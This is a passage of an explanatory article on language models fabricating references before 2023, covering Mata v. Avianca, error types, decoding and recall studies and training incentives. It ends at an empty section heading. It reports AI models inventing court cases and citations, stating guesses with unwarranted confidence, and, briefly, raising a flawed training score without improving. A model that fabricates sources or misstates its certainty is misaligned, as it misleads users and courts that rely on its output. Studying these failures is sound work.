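# What was known about language models fabricating references before 2023

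## Fabricated references and what it means to have known about them

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. The most familiar product built on one is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Language models sometimes produce references to scientific papers, web pages and court decisions that do not exist. The general public learned of this flaw in 2023, when a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers and their firm for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. People who built and studied language models had come across invented references years earlier. How much they knew by the end of 2022 is harder to establish, because references go wrong in several ways, and because noticing a flaw once shows much less knowledge than being able to measure how often it happens, explain it or warn others about it.

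One of the invented decisions appeared in the lawyers' filing as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). LawShelf's *Legal Citation* explains that references to American court decisions give, in a fixed order, the names of the parties, a volume number, the abbreviation of the reporter (the series of books that prints the decisions), the page on which the decision begins, and the court and year in parentheses. This reference is to a decision supposedly issued in 2019 by the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, and printed in volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, starting on page 1339.

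The volume exists and contains decisions from 2019, but the cited location belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, a case from another court, as Judge Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the opinion imposing the sanctions. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the decision was not authentic and that no party called Varghese had appeared before the court since its electronic filing system began in 2010. The text of the decision, which the lawyers supplied later, carried a real docket number (the number under which a court files a case), but it belonged to a different case. Nearly every component of the reference passes inspection by itself. The reference is false because no decision matches all of them, which a reader can discover only by checking the volume or calling the court.

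### Fabricated, corrupted and misused references

A fabricated reference, such as *Varghese*, points to a work or court case that does not exist. A corrupted reference points to a real work but has a wrong author, title, year, page or identifier. A misused reference correctly identifies a real work, but the work does not support the claim.

The *Varghese* text also contains examples of corruption and misuse, since ChatGPT filled it with citations to other decisions. It cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008), but the Supreme Court issued the real decision in 1996, and its location is 516 U.S. 217. It cites *In re BDC 56 LLC*, a real decision at 330 F.3d 111 (2d Cir. 2003), as 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005). In both citations, the name and volume number are correct, but the reporter, page, court and year are wrong. *In re Rimstat*, 212 F.3d 1039 (7th Cir.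 2000), has the right name and location, but the *Varghese* text cites it as authority on the federal bankruptcy stay, the automatic halt to lawsuits against a bankrupt party. The real decision concerns sanctions for lawyers' misconduct and does not discuss the stay. The *Zicherman* reference is misused as well as corrupted, because the real decision does not discuss the bankruptcy stay either and would not support the argument even if cited correctly.

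Scientific references go wrong in the same ways. In *ChatGPT: these are not hallucinations*, Emsley (2023) describes asking the chatbot for literature on the thalamus, a brain region, and antipsychotic drugs, and receiving five references. One led to a well-known study that did not focus on the thalamus. Emsley could not trace three of the others by author, title or journal, and the digital object identifiers (permanent codes for articles) led to unrelated papers. Emsley observes that invented references get most of the attention because they are the easiest to detect. A failed search is enough to make a reader suspect that a reference is fabricated, but finding a corrupted one requires comparing it field by field with the real one, and finding a misused one requires reading the work.

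Researchers draw the line between these failures in different places, and the choice changes their numbers a good deal. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, a benchmark for software that checks references, give each of five fields (title, authors, identifier, venue, year) a 1 if it agrees with the scholarly record and a 0 if it does not, and then multiply:

S = title × authors × identifier × venue × year

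A single zero makes the product zero, and the reference counts as fake, although the matching rules allow variant spellings of names and small differences of date between a preprint and its published version. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of reference lists in computing education research, uses a narrower definition. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no such publication and the entry also contained verifiably invented information; a missing author or venue did not count. Emsley cites a study of 115 references from ChatGPT, of which 47% were fabricated, 46% were authentic but inaccurate, and 7% were authentic and accurate. The failure rate for that sample is 47% if only nonexistent works count as failures, and 93% if every inaccuracy does.

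The line between corrupted and fabricated references is blurred. If the title, authors and venue are all wrong, it is hard to tell which real work the reference was corrupted from. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested three recent models with web search switched on and found both entries in which those fields were wrong together and entries with one isolated error. The models got 83.6% of individual fields right but only 50.9% of entries entirely right.

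### What a language model does

Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, a blog post that introduced many programmers to the subject, explains the principle with a model that uses only four letters, h, e, l and o, and trains on the word "hello". The word provides four training examples: "h" is followed by "e", "he" by "l", "hel" by "l", and "hell" by "o". For each example, the model gives every letter a score. In Karpathy's illustration, the untrained model, given "h", scores "h" at 1.0, "e" at 2.2, "l" at −3.0 and "o" at 4.1. A standard formula, the softmax, converts these scores into probabilities of about 84% for "o" and 13% for "e", the correct answer. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that "e" scores a little higher next time and the other letters a little lower, and repeats this many times.

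The program writes by drawing a letter according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again from the longer text. Later models use word fragments instead of single letters and train on far more material, but they write in the same loop. No step in this loop consults a catalogue or checks whether a name belongs to a real person. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, accordingly call ChatGPT a tool for processing language rather than information.

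### Hallucination, faithful and factual

Hallucination is the usual name for fluent model output that its source or the facts do not support. In summarisation and translation, a model works from a text, and its output is faithful if that text supports it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) used this sense when it defined hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which was the standard definition at the time. When a model answers a question from general knowledge, there is no source text, so the test is whether the output is factual, meaning true of the world.

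Factuality and faithfulness can conflict. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. That answer is factual but unfaithful to the passage. "221B Baker Street" would have been faithful, even though Holmes never existed. Researchers who work with source texts also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. If an article reports that a company missed its sales forecast and the summary says the company beat it, the error is intrinsic. If the summary names the company's auditor and the article doesn't, the addition is extrinsic, even if the name is correct.

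A person who asks a chatbot for papers on a topic usually supplies no document, so an invented paper counts as a factual error. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who reports hallucinations should state which record they use as the standard of truth, and they allow a verdict of "unknown" as well as true and false. For references, the record consists of library catalogues, publishers' databases and law reports, none of which is complete. A search that finds nothing is strong evidence of fabrication, but a search for a real but obscure book or unpublished ruling can also find nothing.

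### Where the word came from, and who objects to it

Pearson (2024), in *Why "Hallucination"?*, found John Tait using the term in 1982, long before Karpathy's post or the 2018 machine translation paper by researchers working with Google, to which journalists have often traced it. Tait used "hallucination of matches" to describe how FRUMP, an early text-parsing program, would find the story it expected in a text, whatever the text contained. His complaint that the program produced complete misreadings "without leaving any indication that it has had difficulty" would fit *Varghese* well.

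In image processing, "hallucination" had a more positive sense. Eric Mjolsness used it in a doctoral thesis for the deliberate production of clean fingerprint patterns from random input, and Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used it in 1999 for the pixels that their program added to sharpen pictures of faces. (Pearson dates the thesis to 1985. The title page of Mjolsness's *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* gives the year 1986 and a submission date of September 1985, so two correct references to it may give different years.) All three researchers used the word for everything the program added, good or bad. Pearson thinks this broader usage never spread to work on text, but Karpathy's post is at least a partial exception, because it applies the word to one nonexistent web address and, in a caption, to whole pages of generated mathematics.

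Emsley objects to the term "hallucination" because hallucinations are false perceptions, and a chatbot that supplies a nonexistent paper has not misperceived anything. Emsley prefers "fabrication" and "falsification", which the US Office of Research Integrity defines as making up data or results and as altering or omitting them. But these terms describe research misconduct, so they suggest that someone is to blame. "Confabulation", the psychiatric word for false memories that fill a gap without any intention to deceive, avoids that suggestion. *Confabulation* (2024) says the word is also popular because it does not imply that a program has sensory experiences and is more considerate of people with mental illness. In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject "confabulation" because it still borrows from the human mind. They also reject "hallucination" and "bullshit",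 the philosophers' term for talk that is indifferent to truth, for the same reason.

Some critics also suspect a motive behind the term "hallucination". The United Nations University has published the objection that the word shifts blame from the developers to the software. It may well have that effect now, but Pearson's history is evidence against the idea that companies coined it for that purpose. The adjective "fabricated" is easier to defend than any of these nouns because it describes the reference, which is to a work that does not exist, whatever happened inside the program that produced it.

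### The systems, from 2015 to 2023

| Date | System or event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | Karpathy publishes samples from networks that write one character at a time |
| 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2, a general-purpose language model |
| 2020 | OpenAI releases its much larger successor, GPT-3 |
| 15 November 2022 | Meta releases Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and withdraws it two days later |
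| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a revised GPT-3 |
| 1 March 2023 | The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* file the brief that cites *Varghese* |

ChatGPT was released three months before the filing, and only the first of those months fell in 2022. So most of what anyone could have known about the flaw by the end of 2022 had to come from older systems, which far fewer people had used.

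### Four senses of "known"

In the weakest sense, a flaw is known once someone has found and checked a single case of it. Karpathy reported such a case when he noted that a web address in one of the 2015 samples did not exist. His observation establishes that a language model can invent a reference, but not how often it does so.

Answering that question requires measurement, with a named model, a fixed way of prompting it, a sample, and a rule for what counts as false. Walters and Wilder, for instance, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 documents and checked all 636 works cited in them. Such counts came late for ChatGPT. When Athaluri and colleagues published *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality* in April 2023, a month after the *Mata* filing, they knew of no earlier study that had checked the validity of ChatGPT's references. There may still have been earlier counts for other models, and many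 fabrications that people noticed but didn't count.

A flaw can also be known in the sense that someone has explained it. A good explanation identifies the cause and predicts where the errors will cluster. It can come before any measurement, since anyone who understands the training procedure can analyze it. For example, if models reproduce references largely from memory, they should do worse on papers too new to be in their training data. Rao and Callison-Burch found that they do, with accuracy 27.7 percentage points lower on recent papers than on popular ones, even though the models could search the web.

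Whether the people exposed to a flaw could have known of it depends on whether anyone had told them. Specialists can observe, measure and explain a fault for years in publications that no lawyer or doctor reads. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, reviewed definitions of the term across disciplines and found hardly any outside computer science from before ChatGPT's launch. A warning can also reach its readers but be too general to help them. As Athaluri and colleagues mention, OpenAI acknowledged in its notes on ChatGPT that answers might sound plausible but be incorrect or nonsensical. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who used ChatGPT for the *Mata* brief, testified that he had taken it for a "super search engine". Someone who thought of it that way could read such a warning and expect outdated or irrelevant cases, without suspecting that a case might not exist.

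## How a language model writes a reference to a work that does not exist

A language model without a search tool has no index of works, unlike a search engine, which can return only documents in its index. It therefore writes a reference the way it writes everything else, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time.

### Composing a reference token by token

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, treat a language model as a probability distribution over texts. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it (the vertical bar means "given"):

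P(text) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

Take *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). In a passage about an injured airline passenger, an airline is a likely name after "v.". After the names of the parties, the fixed order of American legal references leaves the model little choice about what kind of item comes next but a great deal of choice about which one. Hundreds of page numbers look equally natural after "925 F.3d". The year 2019 does fit volume 925, as one would expect if the model draws each field in the light of the earlier ones. (The probabilities behind this particular reference are not public, so this account is a reconstruction.)

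Some made-up figures illustrate how errors add up. Suppose that a reference has five fields (authors, title, journal, year and pages) and that the model gets each one right with probability 0.8 when all the earlier ones are right. The chance of having made no mistake is 64% after two fields, 51% after three, 41% after four and 33% after five:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.328

About two references in three contain an error, although all of them have five fields in the correct order with the correct punctuation. To get 90% of references entirely right, the model would have to get each field right about 98% of the time.

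Rao and Callison-Burch, reviewing earlier counts, report that models consistently get titles right most often and digital object identifiers least often, and that every model has trouble with volume and page numbers. This is probably because the words of a title relate to the paper's subject, while the subject does not help to predict a page number. Errors also tend to occur together in the same entry. In Rao and Callison-Burch's own test, 83.6% of fields were right and 50.9% of entries were entirely right. If the errors had been independent, only 41% of five-field entries would have been entirely right, and fewer of longer ones.

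Errors within a reference can be expected to cluster, because a language model continues its own text. Once the model has written a title that belongs to no paper, no volume or page number can be correct. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion. They add that a model is unlikely to stop and write that it doesn't know, because its training texts seldom contain such retractions. These retractions must be even rarer in published bibliographies.

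The parts of a fabricated reference are often real, even though the combination does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that the fabricated references Walters and Wilder collected from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 invariably named real journals, with article titles that did not exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) points out that many also named real authors. Journal names and prominent authors recur in thousands of texts, so the model has had many chances to learn them.

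Kalai and Vempala show that writing one token at a time is not enough to explain fabricated references. Any probability distribution over whole texts can be expressed as next-token probabilities, so a model that had memorized every reference in the world would write correct ones by the same process. They allow that real networks, which have limited computing power, may write openings that they cannot complete truthfully. Even so, writing token by token only makes fabrication possible, and how often it happens depends on how good the probabilities are where the text needs a particular fact.

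### Form before content

Karpathy's samples from 2015 show a model that had good probabilities for the format and poor ones for the facts. One of the networks learned from 96 megabytes of raw Wikipedia text, including the markup that editors use for links and citations. It then produced a garbled passage of history with a link to a Yahoo web address that ended in a long file name of digits and letters. The address did not exist, and Karpathy wrote that "the model just hallucinated it".

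Another sample from the network contains the template that Wikipedia's editors use to cite journal articles. The template's name and dividers are correct, but its identifier field contains "Cerling Nonforest Department", its format field contains "Newlymeslated", and it gives no author, title or journal. The network also generated an imitation of the file in which Wikipedia stores an article, with an invented identification number and time of editing. It closed all of the file's tags in the right order.

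Karpathy also recorded the order in which such patterns appear. He trained a network on *War and Peace* and sampled its output every 100 rounds. After 100 rounds, it produced clumps of jumbled letters separated by spaces. Quotation marks and full stops appeared at about 300 rounds, short common words at 500, and correctly spelled words and names at about 2,000. Themes that span several words emerged much later. Spaces and full stops occur in every sentence, so the network is trained on them in every round, while a particular fact may appear once in the book.

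Karpathy examined a network as it processed Wikipedia text and found one unit that was active inside web addresses and inactive outside them. The network also assigned very high probability to each character of the standard opening of an address. Apparently it could detect when it was inside an address, which is enough to continue the address in the right style but doesn't help produce one that works.

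The same kind of network can also get long passages right. After training on the source code of the Linux operating system, one such network sometimes began a new file by reproducing the GNU software license notice character by character, then wrote code that used undefined variables. The notice appears at the top of a great many Linux files.

The evidence is a few samples that Karpathy chose because they were striking, and nobody counted how often the model invented things. The invented content was also too absurd to mislead a reader. Kalai and Vempala similarly say that hallucination was not a major problem for older models that predicted each word from the previous two, because those models mostly produced gibberish. Readers could mistake an invented citation for a real one only after larger models made the content plausible.

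### What random choice adds

A program can choose the next token from the probabilities in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Beam search keeps several partial texts and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold p. Drawing at random can reduce repetition. When Karpathy turned the randomness down almost to zero, a network trained on essays about startups repeated one phrase about startups over and over.

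Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, measured how much this variety reduces accuracy. They took the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2017 and gave their models the title and first sentence of each. The main results come from a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), trained on news articles. An automatic fact-checker compared the first five sentences of each continuation with Wikipedia and labeled each sentence supported, refuted or impossible to verify.

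| Method | Supported, of all sentences | Supported, of those supported or refuted | Distinct four-token sequences per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | 13.0% | 70.2% | 144 |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.9% | 70.8% | 137 |
| Greedy decoding | 19.6% | 78.7% | 67 |
| Beam search | 25.5% | 84.5% | 60 |
| Delayed beam search | 17.5% | 79.0% | 112 |
| Wikipedia's own text | 36.6% | 93.0% | 222 |

Beam search produced nearly twice as many supported sentences as top-k sampling, but much of the advantage came from repeating the same true statement. When each supported fact was counted only once, the two methods were almost level, at 11.9% and 11.1% of sentences. Beam search still made fewer refuted claims. Massarelli and colleagues suggest that a random choice does most harm inside a name, where one wrong token can make the whole sentence false. Their method, delayed beam search, picks the first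 token of each sentence at random and completes the sentence by beam search. This kept most of beam search's accuracy with far less repetition.

The absolute percentages are not very reliable, because the fact-checker caught fewer than 6% of the sentences that human annotators judged to be refuted. The annotators themselves rated 41% of verifiable sentences as supported for top-k sampling and 65% for beam search, so the gap between these two methods is reliable. Greedy decoding scored only 42%, which suggests that removing randomness does not by itself make a model accurate.

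Three years later, Lee, Ping and colleagues tested larger models in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022). They mainly measured the share of named items in the output, such as people, places and dates, that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. This measure counts some true statements as errors, since no article contains everything, but it agreed fairly well with an expert's judgments. With true prompts and nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, the error rate was 63.7% for a model with 126 million parameters and 33.3% for one with 530 billion. Greedy decoding lowered these rates to 48.6% and 20.9%.

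Lee and colleagues reasoned that randomness is more dangerous late in a sentence, when the earlier words have narrowed down what can truthfully follow. Almost anything may follow "Barack Obama", but after "Barack Obama was born in" a change from 1961 to 1962 makes the sentence false. So they lowered the threshold with each token:

pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast the threshold falls, and ω is its minimum. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 0.3 from the twelfth onward. It returns to 0.9 at the start of each new sentence. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this method cut the error rate from 52.4% to 42.1%, which is close to greedy decoding's 39.9%, and produced much less repetition than greedy decoding.

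Neither study tested references, but random choice should be especially damaging in them. A reference is almost entirely names and numbers, and by the time the model reaches the page number, only one answer is right.

Some errors remain under greedy decoding, which involves no random drawing. The 530-billion-parameter model still attributed Nicholas Sparks's novel *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar novels. This is a corrupted reference, and Lee and colleagues attribute such mix-ups to names that appear in similar contexts in the training text. *Testing Our Foundations* contains a similar example from the computing education literature, a reference with a real title and the correct venue that credits prominent scholars in the field who had not written the paper.

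Lee and colleagues traced part of the problem to the way developers cut long documents into pieces for training. A piece may contain a fact about what "he" did without ever naming him. They put the title of the Wikipedia article before each sentence and concentrated the training on the second half of sentences. With these changes and the falling threshold, the largest model's error rate fell to 14.5%. Further training a smaller model on Wikipedia without these changes made almost no difference. By mid-2022, researchers had good evidence that sampling made invention worse and that the model's associations between names were faulty even before sampling.

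### Recall of rare facts

The idea that a language model stores facts was fairly new. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned facts into statements with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and measured how highly a model ranked the right word against every other word in a fixed vocabulary. According to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), the larger version of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, was competitive with systems built to extract facts from text. The 2021 paper also stresses that the scores are minimums, since the model might have given the right answer if the same statement had been worded differently.

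*CoLAKE* (2020) reports that the smaller BERT ranked the right word first for only 32.5% of the facts in one collection and 11.4% in another. Without the easy questions, the figures dropped to 23.3% and 5.7%, so some of what looked like knowledge was good guessing.

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, set a more practical test. They fine-tuned models to answer questions with no document to consult, which they called closed-book question answering. A model must then "look up information" in its own parameters (the quotation marks are theirs), and it produces the answer through the usual calculation of likely tokens. Larger models did much better. On one set of trivia questions, *Knowledge Prompts* (2022) gives scores of 17.4% for a small version of Google's T5 model, 28.3% for a larger one, and 51.0% for the 11-billion-parameter version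 of Roberts and colleagues, which also had extra training on names.

Half the questions still got a wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (November 2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues examined which questions models get wrong by counting how often each fact appeared in the training data. For Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were roughly 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

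Kandpal and colleagues found that people who were given the necessary text were most accurate on the rarest questions, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training data. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had only ever had a few. The experiment is strong evidence that repetition causes better recall, although the document counts are rough. In a manual check of 300 documents that the method had marked as relevant, only 60% contained relevant information.

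Mallen, Asai and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (December 2022). They wrote 14,000 questions about subjects of widely varying popularity, measured by monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Questions about who wrote a work, a detail every reference includes, were among those on which accuracy was low and depended strongly on popularity in the larger models. Questions about a subject's country were much easier, because a model can often guess the country from a name.

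Mallen and colleagues found that larger models improved mainly on popular facts, while Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains on rare ones as well. They chose their questions and defined rarity differently, which may explain the disagreement. It matters little in practice, because Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need a quadrillion parameters to match people on rare questions, according to their introduction, or more than a quintillion, according to their detailed analysis. The largest BLOOM model was thousands of times smaller than the first figure and millions of times smaller than the second. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), reports that failures on rare facts have persisted even as larger models have improved on average.

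### Why most papers and cases are rare facts

A few papers and court decisions are famous, and references to them may appear thousands of times in a model's training data. Most are known to few people. An ordinary paper appears in its journal, some indexes, its authors' web pages and the bibliographies of a few later papers. A routine appeal decision appears in a reporter and a handful of later opinions. Each therefore has close to 10 relevant documents, the level at which BLOOM got three in four questions wrong.

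References also give a model little to guess from. A paper's page numbers depend on what else was in the issue, and a court decision's volume and page depend on when the publisher printed it. A model that has not retained these numbers cannot work them out from the subject the way it might guess a person's nationality from their name. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes the answers three popular chatbots gave when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

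Among the studies of late 2022, only Meta's evaluation of Galactica's citations, from the same month as Kandpal and colleagues' paper, tested this prediction on references. Later research confirmed it. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's computer science references were more accurate for works with more citations, and that the model reproduced references almost word for word for works with more than about 1,000 citations. Few papers get that many. The experiment required output in a fixed format that left no room for "I don't know", so it overstates how often a user would receive an invented reference.

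*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* summarizes a larger experiment that supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o generated 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Between 40% and 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. A tendency to recommend well-known works would also produce some of this pattern, so the experiment is weaker evidence about memory than the GPT-4.1 result.

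### A lower bound, and why it spares references

A year after these studies, Kalai and Vempala published a theorem on whether some invention is unavoidable. They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could deduce from other facts, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why. They assume ideal conditions, in which the training documents contain no errors, each document states at most one such fact, and no prompt misleads the model.

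The argument begins with a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If half of the facts in a sample of posts occur exactly once, then about half of all future posts will state a fact that is not in the sample. A calibrated model, in their sense, is one whose statements occur in real text about as often as the model generates them. Such a model must therefore devote about half of its output to statements that it never met in training. It has no means of telling which of these are true, and for every true one there are vast numbers of equally plausible false ones. So nearly all of its new statements are false. In the simplest version of the theorem, with a probability of at least 99%:

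hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7 ÷ √n

M is the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once, C is the model's departure from calibration, and n is the number of training documents. For example, if n is one million, M is 0.5, the model is perfectly calibrated, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the bound is 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%. A more truthful model would have to match the statistics of real text less closely.

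The result for references is very different. Kalai and Vempala point out that authors and institutions want people to notice their publications, so even a paper nobody cites tends to appear on CVs and institutional pages and in several indexes. Apart from very recent papers, few references should occur only once in a large body of web text. If M were 1% instead of 50%, the same calculation would give a bound of about 0.3%. They conclude that it is not statistically necessary for a model to hallucinate references. They also construct a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is at most M. It memorizes every fact in the training data, and they concede that it would be useless as a language model, but it proves that the bound cannot be much higher in general.

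The result applies only to a model before fine-tuning, and developers fine-tune chatbots in ways that change their calibration. The simple version also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have equal expected probability. Without the assumption about expected probability, the error term depends on the size of the training data, and *Innovation* (2026) observes that the bound then guarantees nothing when there is too much data. Developers delete duplicate documents before training, so a reference that appeared several times on the web could appear only once in the training data.

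None of this accounts for failure rates as high as those people observed, such as the 47% fabrication rate in the study of 115 ChatGPT references that Emsley cites. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as the remaining cause. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles, but it must also use them for everything else it learns. This fits the findings of Kandpal and colleagues. Under the theorem, a fact that appears twice in the training data no longer adds to the errors a model is forced to make, but a real network may still fail to recall a fact that appears in ten documents.

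However, limited capacity is only a suggested explanation. Kalai and Vempala did not measure how much of a model's capacity references take up, and the theory does not predict how many repetitions a network needs to retain a reference, or explain why it needs that many. Rarity also does not explain why a model that has not retained a reference writes out a complete one. It could leave the page number blank or answer that it does not know, and how often it does so depends partly on whether training rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance.

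## Why training rewards an answer over an admission of ignorance

Developers first train a chatbot such as ChatGPT to predict an enormous collection of existing text. Then they fine-tune it on good example answers written by people, and finally on people's ratings of its own answers. Training can reward an invented reference at every stage, and it often penalizes "I don't know".

### Predicting text

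In the first stage, the model incurs a penalty for each token. It depends on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next:

penalty = −ln P(actual next token)

If the model gives the right page number a probability of 50%, the penalty is 0.69. At 1%, it is 4.6. A model that has not memorized an article's page number gets the lowest average penalty by spreading its probability over plausible page numbers. Shifting some of that probability to "I don't know" would raise the average penalty, because bibliographies hardly ever contain those words.

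The formula also treats true and false text alike. A model that trains on many pages repeating a superstition lowers its penalty by learning to predict the superstition. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) measured how often models repeat such falsehoods. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health and law, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as truthful. A separate score recorded whether the answer was informative.

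| Who answered | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| A person with internet access (250 questions) | 94% | – | 87% |

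The 58% was the best result of any model in the main experiment. All the models used greedy decoding, so random choice did not cause the errors. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues say larger models did worse because they learn the training text better, including its misconceptions. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions probably did not cause the downward trend.

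The share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall as GPT-3 grew. True but uninformative answers, which include admissions of ignorance, fell from about 23% of all answers to 2%, and most of the answers that replaced them were false. The prompt that encouraged truthfulness nearly tripled the share of true answers but hardly changed the share that were both true and informative. The largest GPT-3 could evidently give noncommittal answers, but it rarely did so by default.

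The finding that larger models are less truthful did not hold for long. Lin and colleagues report in an appendix on newer systems that truthfulness was improving with size again among the largest models, though slowly. Developers had fine-tuned these systems or trained them on more carefully filtered text.

### Why an invented reference is a different error

Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely given the model's training text, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They contrast this with GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123. GPT-3 made that error because it had not learned multiplication well enough, not because its training text made the answer likely.

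A fabricated reference resembles the multiplication error. *Varghese* was presumably not in ChatGPT's training text, which contained only real decisions that looked like it. A model could, however, learn a wrong page number that authors have copied from one another's bibliographies. A model that predicts text better should repeat superstitions more reliably but recall more references correctly. Lee and colleagues' error rates fell by almost half between their smallest and largest models, which fits the second expectation. A TruthfulQA score is therefore a poor guide to how often a model invents references.

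### Copying people who know more than the model

Fine-tuning on human-written answers teaches a model to respond to questions instead of continuing them, but it can also teach the model to admit ignorance too rarely. Leo Gao explained why in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), a post on a forum for AI safety research. Behavior cloning means training a system to imitate recorded human behavior as closely as possible. When people don't know something, they ask for information or admit that they lack it. A model that imitates them learns to do so as often as they do, even if it knows much less.

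Suppose a contractor with an article at hand writes that it appeared in 1996. The model has only a vague record of the article and gives 1995 and 1996 a probability of 30% each, and 1994 and 1997 a probability of 20% each. Training on the contractor's answer may teach the model the correct year, but it also teaches the model to answer questions about an article's date with a definite year, even when it has retained nothing about the article.

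Gao puts the point in a formula, in which x is what the person writes and h is the information that the person had and the model lacks:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) × P(h)

The sum runs over every possible value of h. Drawing an answer from P(x) is equivalent to guessing a value of h and then writing as if one had observed it. In the example, the model in effect picks a year at random and states it as firmly as the contractor did. Gao stresses that nothing in the output reveals that the model had to guess. He writes that the problem already affected GPT-2 and GPT-3, and predicts that it would affect even superhuman models trained by imitation. He also refers readers to a related paper from the same year, by Ortega and colleagues, on "delusions" in models that predict sequences.

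This is compatible with the assumption behind Kalai and Vempala's bound, that training on prediction tends to make models calibrated, because the confidence a model computes can differ from the confidence it states. Suppose a model gives 1996 a probability of 30% as the year a paper appeared, and such guesses are right 30% of the time. Its computed confidence is then calibrated, even though the sentence "It appeared in 1996" doesn't express any uncertainty.

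Gao thought that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to get a higher score, could help, because a consistently overconfident model would score lower. But the score has to track what people want, and a model may find ways to raise a flawed score without improving. Developers therefore usually penalize the model for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Gao pointed out that this penalty discourages corrections to overconfidence as much as any other change.

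### What human ratings reward

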